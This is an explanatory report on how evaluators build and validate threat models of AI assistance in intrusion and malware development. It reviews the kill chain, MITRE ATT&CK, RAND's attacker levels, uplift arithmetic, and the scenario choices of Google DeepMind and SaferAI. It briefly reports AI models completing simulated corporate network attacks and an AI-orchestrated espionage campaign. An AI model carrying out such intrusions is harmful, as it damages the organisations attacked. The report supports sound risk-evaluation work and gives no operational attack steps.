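# Validating threat models for evaluating AI assistance in intrusion and malware development

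## What a threat model does in a cyber evaluation, and what it means to validate one

A cyber evaluation is a test of how much an AI model could help someone break into computer systems or write malware. AI developers and some government bodies run these tests before a model's release. The results inform decisions about which requests the model should refuse, who may use its full capabilities, and whether to release it at all.

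A test score alone does not settle any of that. Someone has to connect the score to a threat model, which is an account of who would attack, what they would attack, what steps they would take, how the AI model would help them and what harm would result. Validating a threat model means checking it against what people know about real attacks and attackers.

### From a solved puzzle to a ransomware attack

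In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks. These are self-contained security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

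Suppose one of those puzzles turns on exploiting a flaw in a program, and the model does it. Before this says much about ransomware, where criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment, several other things have to be true:

- Some criminal group would use the model. It needs access, a way round the safeguards, and a reason to prefer the model to the tools it already has.
- A company worth extorting runs software with a comparable weakness, and its defenders would not catch the intrusion in time.
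- The group can do the rest of the attack: choose the company, get into its network, reach the machines that matter, encrypt them, and collect the money.
- Exploiting flaws was holding the group back in the first place. If it already had more ways in than it could use, the model has solved a problem it did not have.

The AI Security Institute knows this, and it also ran Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network where an attack takes 32 steps and, by the institute's estimate, about 20 hours of human work. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This test covers much more of the attack, but the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, so the institute wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*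 (2026), a model was completing the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts by May, and the institute still said its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended companies.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model has five parts: the attacker, the target, the attack chain, the form of AI assistance and the harm. The attacker's profile covers skill, money, time, infrastructure and motive. Evaluators often grade attackers on RAND's five-level scale, OC1 to OC5, which runs from amateur attempts to the priority operations of the most capable states. The target is a class of victim, grouped by sector, size, systems and level of defence. The attack chain is the sequence of phases from gathering information to the attacker's final objective.

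A threat model can easily leave out what form the AI's assistance takes. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) pointed out that the misuse documented by AI developers was mostly basic: attackers asked a chat assistant technical questions or had it debug their code. Many benchmarks instead measured whether a model could carry out multi-step tasks alone. Either kind of help might matter, but a score for one is poor evidence about the other. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly points out that automated tests, expert red-teaming and human trials each build in a different assumption about the attacker. Automated tests involve no human attacker, red-teaming uses an expert, and trials measure the people researchers were able to recruit.

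Harm is where a threat model can become arithmetic. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the non-profit SaferAI, express the risk of each scenario as expected economic damage per year, built from four factors:

*expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack*

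A capability test bears most directly on the probability of success. It says rather little about how many people will try.

### Two ways of describing an attack

Most cyber threat models borrow their steps from one of two frameworks that defenders built for their own use.

The older is the kill chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it from US military targeting doctrine and divided an intrusion into seven phases:

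1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packages malicious code with something that will trigger it.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target's environment, for instance as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, by way of a software flaw or a deceived user.
5. Installation: the attacker plants software that preserves access.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine opens a channel to the attacker.
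7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came for, typically stealing data.

The paper claims that an attacker must get through every phase, so a defender can stop an attempt by blocking any one of them. In the campaign it uses as an illustration, the attackers arrived in December with a previously unknown exploit, but the attempt failed because the defenders blocked its delivery. Evaluators can infer from this example that a model that writes better exploits doesn't help an attacker whose attempt fails at another phase.

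The claim holds for a single attempt, but real attackers try again. Hutchins and colleagues expected repetition to favour the defender, because intruders reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their costs down, and defenders learn to recognise what gets reused. If AI makes new tools cheap, that part of the argument weakens, and the threat model needs to cover the number of attempts as well as the quality of each.

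The other framework is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, began in 2013. It separates tactics, which are the attacker's goals at different stages (the "why" in MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*), from techniques, which are the ways of achieving them (the "how"). For example, an attacker might pursue the tactic Initial Access by sending a targeted email with a malicious attachment, which is a technique. The version for company networks has 15 tactics and 227 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026). Older papers list 14 tactics because MITRE had not yet split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, as announced in its *Updates* (April 2026).

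Unlike the kill chain, ATT&CK does not put its tactics in a fixed order, and an intrusion need not include all of them. An evaluator who builds a threat model from ATT&CK therefore has to supply the sequence. ATT&CK also draws mainly on published incident reports and threat intelligence, so it mostly omits behaviour that defenders have not noticed or have chosen not to describe.

### Baseline, uplift and bottleneck

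The baseline is the estimated success, frequency or harm of an attack when AI gives no meaningful help. Uplift is the change from that baseline when the attacker has a given AI capability. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, where more people can carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. Murray and colleagues also count target uplift, where attackers can take on bigger or better-defended victims.

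Every estimate of uplift needs a baseline, and researchers choose different ones. Murray and colleagues use a hypothetical world where AI is absent or useless to attackers, which they estimate with statistics from the years before attackers widely adopted AI. A controlled trial might instead compare people who have the model with people who have a search engine. Uplift will probably look larger when measured against no AI than against today's ordinary tools, so an uplift figure means little unless its baseline is stated.

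A bottleneck is a phase that uses a large share of the attacker's resources or often stops the attack. In an invented attack with three phases, an attacker who reaches each phase succeeds at it with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the whole attack succeeds 9% of the time. An AI model that doubles the chance of success at the first phase, from 0.2 to 0.4, raises this to 18%. One that makes success at the last phase certain raises it only to 10%, though it might well make for a more impressive demonstration.

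Phishing may be a real example. Language models write fluent deceptive emails, and researchers have put a lot of work into measuring how well they do it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for the effect in reports of phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT was released in November 2022. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. The supply of free domains seems to have mattered more than how well the emails were written. This evidence is only suggestive, because complaint totals are coarse and do not show whether individual emails became more effective. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools.

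### Four questions inside the word "realistic"

Evaluators often call a scenario realistic, or have a panel agree that it is. The word covers at least four separate questions:

1. Does this attack happen, or could it?
2. Are its steps complete, and do they connect the way the threat model has them connect?
3. Does the test measure those steps?
4. Are the numbers attached to the attack right?

A threat model can describe a real threat even if the evaluation based on it is a poor test. For example, ransomware attacks on small companies happen, but that does not make a cryptography puzzle a good test of whether an AI assistant helps people carry them out.

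Incident records are the natural evidence for whether an attack happens. Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff, to choose seven kinds of attack to study. Whether an attack *could* happen is harder to establish, because the past is a biased guide. Murray and colleagues removed scenarios they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This is sensible for a world without AI, but people fear that AI will bring such attacks within a hobbyist's reach, and a filter that relies on past behaviour could remove the scenario at issue.

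Incident records help less with the steps. Most detected intrusions reveal only a few facts about a single phase, as Hutchins and colleagues noted, and analysts have to reconstruct the others. So evaluators turn to expert review. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) describes workshops where police and policy specialists examined the attack lifecycle, the choice of scenarios, the attacker profiles, the test prompts and the scoring criteria at separate stages. This lets reviewers object specifically to a missing step. A panel asked only whether a scenario is realistic might approve it without checking the steps.

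Validating the link between a test and the step it represents requires comparing the two, and the gaps are easy to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks in 2026 and found that they mostly measure how well a model constructs exploits. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 prompts as a more realistic test of chat assistance, but none covers initial access or moving between machines in a network. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cautions that question-and-answer tests may not, on their own, reflect an attacker's higher-order competence. Human trials are the most direct remedy, since they measure what people achieve with and without the model. But the participants are volunteers in a safe environment, and a criminal group with months to work may do better or worse.

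Incident data can anchor a threat model's baseline numbers, and trials can measure how much speed or success on particular tasks changes with AI assistance. Once attackers have the capability in question, the uplift figures can be checked against later events. Until then, they rest mostly on expert judgement. Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They have a good reason for publishing them anyway, which is that experts who disagree with a specific number can find out exactly where they disagree.

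### Why nobody can check the answer directly

Ideally, an evaluator would observe how often a given kind of attacker succeeds against a given kind of company, with and without a given model. Nobody can observe this, because the attacker is a hypothetical type, the model may not be public yet, and running the experiment on real victims would be a crime.

Waiting to see what attacks follow an AI model's release does not fully solve the problem of validating a threat model. After release, the developer adds safeguards and defenders adopt the same tools, so conditions no longer match those in the threat model. Investigators see only the attacks that somebody detected, and often cannot tell whether AI contributed. Even a perfect record of attacks would not show what would have happened without AI.

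Evaluators therefore validate a threat model in pieces. They check the parts they can observe, such as how common an attack is or how long a task takes, and use expert judgement to combine them. A common procedure is the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers and reasons. Agreement is real evidence when experts from different backgrounds reach similar estimates separately, particularly if their reasons differ. It is weaker evidence when they have all read the same incident reports, because they may share blind spots. In either case, agreement is evidence about the attack but cannot replace an observed success rate.

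### The if-then rule

This matters in practice because AI companies' safety policies usually take the form "if the model reaches a certain dangerous capability, then apply certain safeguards". *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes two typical triggers: the model significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, or it can carry out whole attacks without human intervention. Companies favour capability triggers because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and are a better guide to risk than the computing power used in training.

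The threat model sits between the "if" and the "then", as the reason for believing that this capability leads to that harm. If it has the wrong bottleneck, the rule fires on a skill that was not stopping anyone, and the developer restricts a tool that defenders also use while the attackers carry on much as before. If it leaves out a phase, the rule may not fire at all. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, on 50 tasks. It succeeded at 6.25% of the exploitation work but 40% of the work on avoiding detection. A threat model concerned only with exploitation would have called it nearly harmless and missed the area where it did best. (Only 11 of the 50 tasks fell, and the authors suspect that the evasion tasks were easier for the model because they demanded less exact syntax. The gap may partly reflect the tasks.)

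A threat model can also assume the wrong attacker. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the frameworks concentrate on low-skilled actors and generally contain little about expert, well-funded groups, which could do the most damage. A model might help novices too little to cross the threshold but still save an expert team weeks of work.

Murray and colleagues object more broadly that the rule never measures risk, so a company that applies it cannot say how much its safeguards reduced the risk or whether they are sufficient. The Forum itself lists how to translate test performance into risk as an open question. In the rule's defence, it does not need an accurate figure for annual damage. The trigger only has to come before the harm, and a company unsure of its numbers can set it early. This makes errors in the numbers less serious, but it does not help with a missing step or a test of the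 wrong skill, because a trigger on the wrong capability can be late however low the company sets it.

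## Choosing the attacks, attackers and targets to model

Evaluators can't model every cyberattack, so they have to choose a few. They will probably not test for a capability that matters only in an attack they didn't choose. Two groups have described their choices in enough detail for others to criticise. Google DeepMind derived seven attack types from records of real attacks. SaferAI listed combinations of attacker, target and method, then discarded most of them to arrive at nine scenarios.

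### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a basket of typical attacks so that they could track how AI changes what each attack costs the attacker. They took the idea from statisticians, who measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary goods.

They filled it from three sources:

- The catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The team also analysed what known hacking groups from more than 20 countries did with Gemini, Google's own AI model. Attackers researched published vulnerabilities, for example, and worked on more persuasive fraudulent emails.
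- Threat intelligence from Mandiant, a security company that Google owns. Its staff reconstruct attacks phase by phase while they help companies recover from breaches. They also monitor clients' networks and research attackers.
- A public list of significant cyber incidents. The paper credits this to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, but its reference links to a University of Maryland database. Anyone who wanted to repeat the selection would have to find out which list the team used.

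These sources partly make up for each other's gaps. The Gemini records show what attackers want from AI, but only for attackers Google could see and identify. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer would not appear in them. Mandiant's records and the public list show which attacks do damage, whether or not anyone used AI.

The team then favoured attacks that happen often, attacks with severe consequences (financial loss, disruption, damaged reputation, exposure of sensitive data) and attacks that AI was likely to make easier or more numerous. To judge AI's likely effect, they looked for stages where a shortage of ingenuity, time or specialist skill had held attackers back.

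Seven types remained:

1. Phishing.
2. Malware, including ransomware.
3. Denial of service, where the attacker overloads a service until it stops working.
4. Man-in-the-middle attacks, where the attacker intercepts communication between two parties.
5. SQL injection, where the attacker gets a website to run database commands.
6. Zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
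7. Cross-site scripting, where the attacker plants malicious scripts in web content.

The criteria are sensible, but the paper sets no cut-off for any of them and does not explain how the team weighed frequency against severity. It supports each type of attack with two or three examples, some of which are odd evidence that the attack is common. For man-in-the-middle attacks, two of the three examples are a piece of adware and a Wi-Fi vulnerability. Cross-site scripting is one of the seven types on the list but is missing from the paper's analysis of the bottlenecks in each type.

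### Why SaferAI wanted whole attacks

Murray and colleagues started from these seven types but decided that they could not use them unchanged, because the types do not cover the full sequence of events in an attack. Phishing, for instance, is one step. A deceptive email does little damage until somebody uses the access it provides, and the damage depends on whether they use it to, for example, read one employee's mail or encrypt a hospital's files.

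Most of the other types have the same problem. SQL injection, zero-day attacks and cross-site scripting are ways of exploiting a weakness, and malware is a tool. Denial of service comes closest to a complete attack, since the interruption is itself the harm. The types also overlap. A criminal group might get in by phishing and then run malware that exploits a zero-day flaw, combining three of the seven types in one attack. Google DeepMind lists one ransomware attack, on the lender LoanDepot, as an example of phishing and another, WannaCry, as an example of malware.

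SaferAI needed clearly defined categories that did not overlap because it wanted to estimate annual damage. Estimating the damage from a successful attack requires defining success, and overlapping categories would count some attacks twice. Google DeepMind mainly wanted to know which phases of an attack AI makes cheaper, and loose categories are less of a problem for that purpose. Even so, when the team asked experts what attacks cost, it gave them whole historical attacks to consider.

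SaferAI consulted cybersecurity experts and wrote fuller descriptions of attacks, such as ransomware that enters through a public-facing application, or sabotage of industrial control systems. The method of attack, which SaferAI calls the vector, became one of three dimensions in its scenarios, along with the attacker and the target. Murray and colleagues considered adding the attacker's intent and the target's level of defence, but decided that the first three dimensions largely determine them.

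### Five levels of attacker

SaferAI used the OC1 to OC5 scale for attackers, which comes from a 2024 RAND report on protecting the weights of AI models, the files of learned numbers a thief would need to run a stolen model. RAND wrote the report to help AI companies work out which attackers their security could stop.

| Level | Kind of operation | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Many hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately |
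| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic, with moderate effort or no particular target | Many professional hackers working alone, and capable groups when the target is a low priority |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies, and the top states, which can run more than 100 such operations a year |
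| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most capable states, a handful of times |

Skill, staff, time and money all increase along this scale. At OC1 and OC2, the attacker is often one person and puts limited effort into any single victim. From OC3 upwards, RAND advises defenders to assume that the attacker has some unexpected advantage, such as being an insider, holding a zero-day exploit, or having studied the system for longer than its developers did. OC4 attackers have the resources of a state, including large numbers of zero-day exploits and techniques that may be years ahead of public knowledge. An OC5 operation is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art spending years on it. They have a budget of up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and access that the state has built over decades.

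Budgets are an unreliable measure of what the most capable attackers can do. An analyst might estimate that an exploit for a web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. RAND points out that a state which already has the exploit can reuse it, so its next operation costs far less than the analyst estimated. The experts RAND interviewed also agreed more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5.

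The OC scale combines an attacker's skill and resources into one level, but AI may raise skill without adding resources. A hobbyist with a very capable model might write code like an OC3 group and still have a hobbyist's money, infrastructure and contacts, so no single level describes that person well. An evaluator can use the OC level as shorthand, but should also write out the full attacker profile and state which parts of it the model changes.

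### From operations to actors

RAND graded operations, and one organisation can run operations at several levels. A capable hacker group's untargeted attacks are OC2 operations, but the same group might reach OC3 when it concentrates on one valuable company.

SaferAI needed a scale for attackers because its risk formula includes the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues therefore define an OC3 actor as one that would perform OC3 operations at most, so much of what the actor does may fall below that level. If experts picture a criminal group at its best when they estimate its chance of success, but the number of attempts per year includes all its routine work, multiplying the two will overstate the number of successful attacks.

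AI can also let attackers carry out more advanced operations than they could without it. If a model enables an OC2 group to carry out an OC3 operation, the group becomes an OC3 actor by definition. One evaluator might record this as a more successful OC2 group and another as an extra OC3 group. If both entries are added to the same total, the change is counted twice. The simplest remedy is to grade every attacker by what it could do without AI and keep that grade fixed.

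OC3 needs particular care because it groups ransomware gangs with disgruntled employees. RAND grouped them because defending against either requires a similar level of investment, although the measures differ. It scored each method of attack by the OC3 actor best able to carry it out. This is prudent for a defender, who has to stop every actor in the group, but anyone who uses the scores to describe a ransomware gang may credit it with abilities that only an employee has.

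In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the same five levels to the theft of research know-how from AI companies. They identified 44 methods of attack for this new asset, partly because know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In their view, a company might reasonably protect its model weights against OC4 operations and its know-how only against OC2, so the level of defence depends on what the attacker is after, even within one company.

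### Grouping the targets

SaferAI took its targets from the lists of critical infrastructure sectors kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the UK's National Protective Security Authority. Murray and colleagues then grouped sectors that resemble each other in three respects: which parts of their systems an attacker can reach, why someone would attack them, and what happens when they are disrupted. This gave four target types:

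- Financially attractive and data-rich: financial services, healthcare and public health, commercial facilities, information technology.
- Espionage and state interest: the defence industry, government facilities, communications.
- Critical infrastructure with many control systems: energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, critical manufacturing.
- Logistics and national mobility: transportation, emergency services.

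Official lists make the work easier to repeat, and grouping allows evaluators to pool scarce data. But this approach assigns each sector one main motive for attack. Energy companies are grouped with the control-system targets, which suggests sabotage, but criminals also attack them for money. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, to shut down its pipeline. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios has a criminal group attacking infrastructure.

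The lists also consist of organisations, so they have no obvious place for private individuals, whom many frauds target. Banks and hospitals share a target type, even though an interruption at a hospital can endanger lives. This difference has little effect on SaferAI's results because the team measured all harm in dollars. They acknowledge that attacks can cause psychological and physical harm, including deaths, and chose one unit for simplicity and consistency.

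### Nine scenarios from 560 combinations

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, count 560 combinations of attacker level, attack type and target sector. They presumably counted the sectors before grouping them, because 560 is the product of five attacker levels, seven attack types and sixteen sectors.

The team first matched attackers with targets, and then matched those pairs with methods of attack. They cut the list down with four filters:

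1. Historical prevalence. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past.
2. Realism. They removed combinations that they considered unrealistic.
3. Expected uplift. They kept a scenario only if they expected AI to have more than a negligible effect on the attack's chance of success, the number of attacks or the attacker's ability to take on better-defended victims.
4. Duplication. They removed scenarios that were very similar to others.

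They went back several times to four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and revised the list until they had these nine:

| No. | Scenario | Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | OC1 | Financially attractive and data-rich | Social engineering, business email compromise |
| 2 | Data breach | OC2 | Financially attractive and data-rich | Purchased credentials, data theft and extortion |
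| 3 | Initial access broker | OC2 | Financially attractive and data-rich | Phishing, password-stealing malware |
| 4 | Denial of service | OC3 | Financially attractive and data-rich | Traffic from many machines at once |
| 5 | Ransomware, small enterprise | OC3 | Financially attractive and data-rich, small enterprise | Exploit of a public-facing application, double extortion |
| 6 | Ransomware, large enterprise | OC3 | Financially attractive and data-rich, large enterprise | Exploit of a public-facing application, double extortion |
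| 7 | Infrastructure, small facility | OC4 | Critical infrastructure with many control systems, small facility | Move from office systems to control systems, sabotage and disruption |
| 8 | Infrastructure, large facility | OC4 | Critical infrastructure with many control systems, large facility | Move from office systems to control systems, sabotage and disruption |
| 9 | Espionage | OC5 | Espionage and state interest | Malware that keeps changing its code, data theft |

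In business email compromise, the attacker poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a manager or supplier, usually to obtain a payment. In double extortion, the attacker encrypts the victim's files and also steals copies, then threatens to keep the files locked and to release the copies. An initial access broker breaks into organisations and sells the access to other criminals.

Six of the nine scenarios concern financially attractive targets, and none concerns logistics and national mobility. This may well reflect where most attacks happen, but it means the scenarios don't cover how AI affects attacks on transport or emergency services.

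Scenario 3 also has the weakness that SaferAI found in phishing. The broker's part ends when the stolen passwords go on sale, and most of the harm may come later, when a buyer uses them. Murray and colleagues modelled the broker in detail and then made a rougher estimate of the damage from one later use, ransomware. They suggest linking models in future so that the broker scenario's output feeds into a ransomware scenario. This would be an improvement because many criminals specialise in one part of an attack and no single attacker profile fits the whole attack.

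### Pairs that differ only in size

Scenarios 5 and 6 have the same attacker and method and differ only in the size of the target. The same is true of scenarios 7 and 8. SaferAI kept these near-duplicates to find out whether AI helps attackers take on larger and better-defended victims. If it does, the number of attackers and successful attacks should grow faster against the large targets than against the small ones.

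The ransomware pair did not show this. Murray and colleagues report that the estimated number of attackers rose for small enterprises and hardly changed for large ones. Results for the infrastructure pair were mixed. More capable AI brought relatively more attackers to the large facilities, but the number of successful attacks still grew more at the small ones. These estimates came largely from language models the team prompted to act as experts, so they are more useful as an illustration of how such a comparison works than as evidence about real attackers.

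A large company usually has stronger defences than a small one, but it also has more money to pay a ransom. If attacks on large companies increase, AI may have helped attackers get past the defences, or it may have made them keener on large payments. Better estimates would not resolve this ambiguity in the design, but comparing two companies of similar size and wealth, one well defended and one not, would reduce it.

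Attackers can also move from one kind of victim to another. When a gang gives up small companies to concentrate on large ones, attacks on small companies should fall as attacks on large ones rise. Separate models for each company size do not capture this link, and Murray and colleagues accept that it may need to be modelled more directly.

No two of the nine scenarios have the same target and method but different attackers. Comparing two such scenarios could show whether AI allows an OC2 group to do what only an OC3 group could do before, which is close to the concern many safety policies describe when they mention novices.

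### Past attacks as a guide

Filtering by prevalence keeps evaluators from spending months on an attack that appeals to them mainly because it is dramatic, and it gives them data for the baseline. The drawback is that new kinds of attack have no history. A list drawn up in 2024 from past records would have contained no precedent for the AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025.

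Records are incomplete even for old kinds of attack, and state operations are especially likely to be missing. According to RAND, most advanced groups that settle into a victim's network stay there for years before anyone finds them. Many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An evaluator who ranks attacks by recorded frequency will therefore rank state operations too low relative to amateur and criminal attacks.

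Which attacks are common also changes over time, so a list of typical attacks goes out of date without regular revision. Both of SaferAI's ransomware scenarios assume double extortion, but Murray and colleagues themselves mention that Cl0p, a ransomware group well known for that approach, increasingly just steals data without encrypting files. They expect to keep revising and replacing their scenarios, and Google DeepMind plans to keep updating its basket.

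Frequency is also a poor guide to harm. Google DeepMind made severity a separate criterion. SaferAI's four filters do not include severity, but the team kept sabotage and state espionage, which are presumably much rarer than phishing, so they evidently did not apply the prevalence filter mechanically. In the methodology paper, the team say they added some novel elements for variety and looked for attacks that AI might make possible for the first time. The report on the nine scenarios does not list novelty among its filters.

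The final list depends partly on judgement, as any such list must, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement. The report on the nine scenarios gives examples of what the filters removed but no full list. SaferAI's grid already lists 560 combinations, so the team could easily fix this by marking each rejected one with the filter that removed it. Critics could then dispute particular cases. Google DeepMind built its list up from incidents, so it has no matching list of what was left out for critics to check.

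### The hobbyist and the power station

SaferAI's realism filter removed hobbyists who attack critical infrastructure, although people fear that AI will put such attacks within their reach. The realism filter works against the filter for expected uplift, which favours scenarios where AI helps attackers reach better-defended targets. That help would be most striking where an attack is currently impossible, but the realism filter removes those cases. The remaining scenarios cover attacks that people can already carry out and that AI might improve. In the infrastructure scenarios, the attacker is OC4, a level that includes state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. These scenarios can therefore show whether AI makes strong attackers more dangerous, but not whether it enables weaker ones to attack infrastructure.

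Murray and colleagues have a technical reason for avoiding such cases. They measure uplift mostly by dividing the figure with AI by the figure without it. If no hobbyists attack uranium-processing plants, to use their example, the baseline number of attackers is zero and the division is impossible. Modellers would have to choose an absolute number of future attackers with no past figure to start from. Murray and colleagues regard this as a different kind of modelling problem, and say that attacks nobody has yet thought of would need yet another approach.

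Uplift, measured as a ratio, is undefined when no attacks succeed without AI, but leaving out those cases can hide a large part of the risk. In one invented scenario, criminals succeed 100 times a year and cause $1 million of damage each time, and AI doubles the number of successes. The uplift is two, and AI adds $100 million of damage a year. In a second invented scenario, nobody succeeds now, but with AI five attacks a year succeed and cause $50 million of damage each. The uplift is undefined, but AI adds $250 million of damage a year.

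One remedy is to report added damage alongside the ratio, but the evaluator would still have to guess how many hobbyists would want to attack a power station, and the guess may be very poor. It would be easier to ask experts for a threshold. SaferAI already has experts imagine an AI model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. It could ask them at what difficulty a hobbyist's attack on a small water utility would become plausible. The experts could answer without estimating the number of attackers, and a developer would then know when to put the scenario back on the list.

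Evaluators can still exclude combinations of attack, attacker and target as unrealistic, but they should consider why each one is implausible. If the attacker lacks the skill, AI could change that. Evaluators can more confidently exclude combinations in which the attacker has nothing to gain or needs physical access that software can't provide. They should record the reason for each exclusion.

### Picking the attacks where AI should help

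Both groups favoured attacks where they expected AI to make a difference, mostly to save time. Experts may need weeks or months to produce estimates for a single scenario, which seems wasteful for an attack that AI will barely affect.

Murray and colleagues estimate that the AI of late 2025 raises the risk in seven of their nine scenarios. This count isn't evidence that AI raises the risk of most cyberattacks, because the team had already removed the attacks where they expected little effect. The selection didn't guarantee an increase, though, since the estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large enterprises. The team attributes these decreases partly to AI tools hindering the attackers and partly to how the language models handled uncertainty. The size of the change within a scenario can also be informative, regardless of how the scenario was chosen.

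Whether the bias matters depends on the decision being made. A developer that wants to know whether a new model is dangerous should examine the scenarios where harm seems likely. Governments and insurers may want to know how much AI changes cyber risk as a whole, and nine hand-picked scenarios are the wrong sample for that. Murray and colleagues write that they often had to narrow a scenario to make it accurate, and that covering a larger share of the total risk would take many more scenarios.

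In applying this filter at Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues judged which attacks would benefit from AI partly by looking at existing capability evaluations. They also criticise those evaluations for covering vulnerability exploitation heavily while neglecting reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. AI could therefore appear to offer little help with an attack that depends on a neglected skill. The records of real misuse partly correct for this, since attackers try things that nobody has written a benchmark for.

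An easy safeguard would be to include a few scenarios where nobody expects AI to help much, such as theft by an employee who already has the access and knowledge they need. If experts report a large uplift there too, they may be assuming that AI helps with everything, and their other estimates deserve more suspicion. But they might have a good reason that the people who chose the scenarios missed.

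## Breaking an attack into steps and finding its bottlenecks

Once evaluators have chosen a scenario, they have to write out its steps and work out which of them hold attackers back.

SaferAI estimated how likely an attacker is to get through each step, while Google DeepMind estimated what each phase costs. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance, studied one kind of attack in depth and divided it into only two stages.

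### Which steps belong in the chain

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI considered using attack trees, which map the routes an attacker could take through a particular network, but rejected them because they would have had to treat one network as typical of a whole class of victims. Data on specific networks is also scarce, and experts would have had to estimate an enormous number of branches. ATT&CK's tactics are more general and can describe both a hobbyist's simple attack and a state's complicated one.

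The team went through the 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. They included a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. They treated some tactics specially:

- Reconnaissance and Resource Development (preparing malware, exploits and infrastructure) sometimes got a success rate of 100%, because an attacker who has launched an attack must already have completed them. If attackers can't complete them, the number of attempts falls. If they complete them badly, later steps become less likely to succeed.
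- Defense Evasion was sometimes left out or set to 100%. An attacker whom the defenders catch while moving through the network has already failed at moving through the network, so a separate step would count the same failure twice.
- Impact went in only if it covered something that no other step did, such as encrypting the files in a ransomware attack.

These rules prevent double counting, but they make the results harder to interpret tactic by tactic. If AI greatly improves reconnaissance, the improvement will appear as more attempts or a better chance of getting into the network. The reconnaissance step itself stays fixed at 100%, so readers can't use it to judge whether AI helps with reconnaissance.

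### Splitting a tactic into techniques

Some tactics cover methods so different that one probability is hard to estimate. An attacker can get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a flaw in a web server, and AI may help much more with one than with the other. Murray and colleagues used four rules to decide when to split a tactic into techniques:

1. Split it if AI capability needs to be measured differently for different techniques.
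2. Add only the techniques that are essential to the scenario.
3. Keep it whole if it is very unclear how the attacker would proceed, as with a state that has many secret ways into a network.
4. Keep it whole if attackers nearly always succeed at it, because extra detail would hardly change the result.

They then combine the techniques in one of three ways. In the invented example below, an attacker has two techniques that succeed with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, and AI raises the second to 0.6.

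| Combination | What the attacker needs | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Both techniques must work | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| OR | The attacker can try both, and one must work | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| CHOICE | The attacker can try only one, and it must work | 0.35 | 0.50 |

For AND, Murray and colleagues multiply the two probabilities. For OR, they add them and subtract their product, which is correct if the techniques succeed or fail independently. If the same security software blocks both, the true figure without AI is closer to 0.4 than to 0.58. For CHOICE, they assume that attackers pick each technique half the time. With AI, attackers might all switch to the second technique and succeed with probability 0.6.

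The same improvement in one technique doubles the chance of success if the attacker needs every technique to work (AND), but raises it by less than a third if any one is enough (OR). An evaluator who chooses the wrong one of these can therefore badly misestimate the uplift even if every probability is right.

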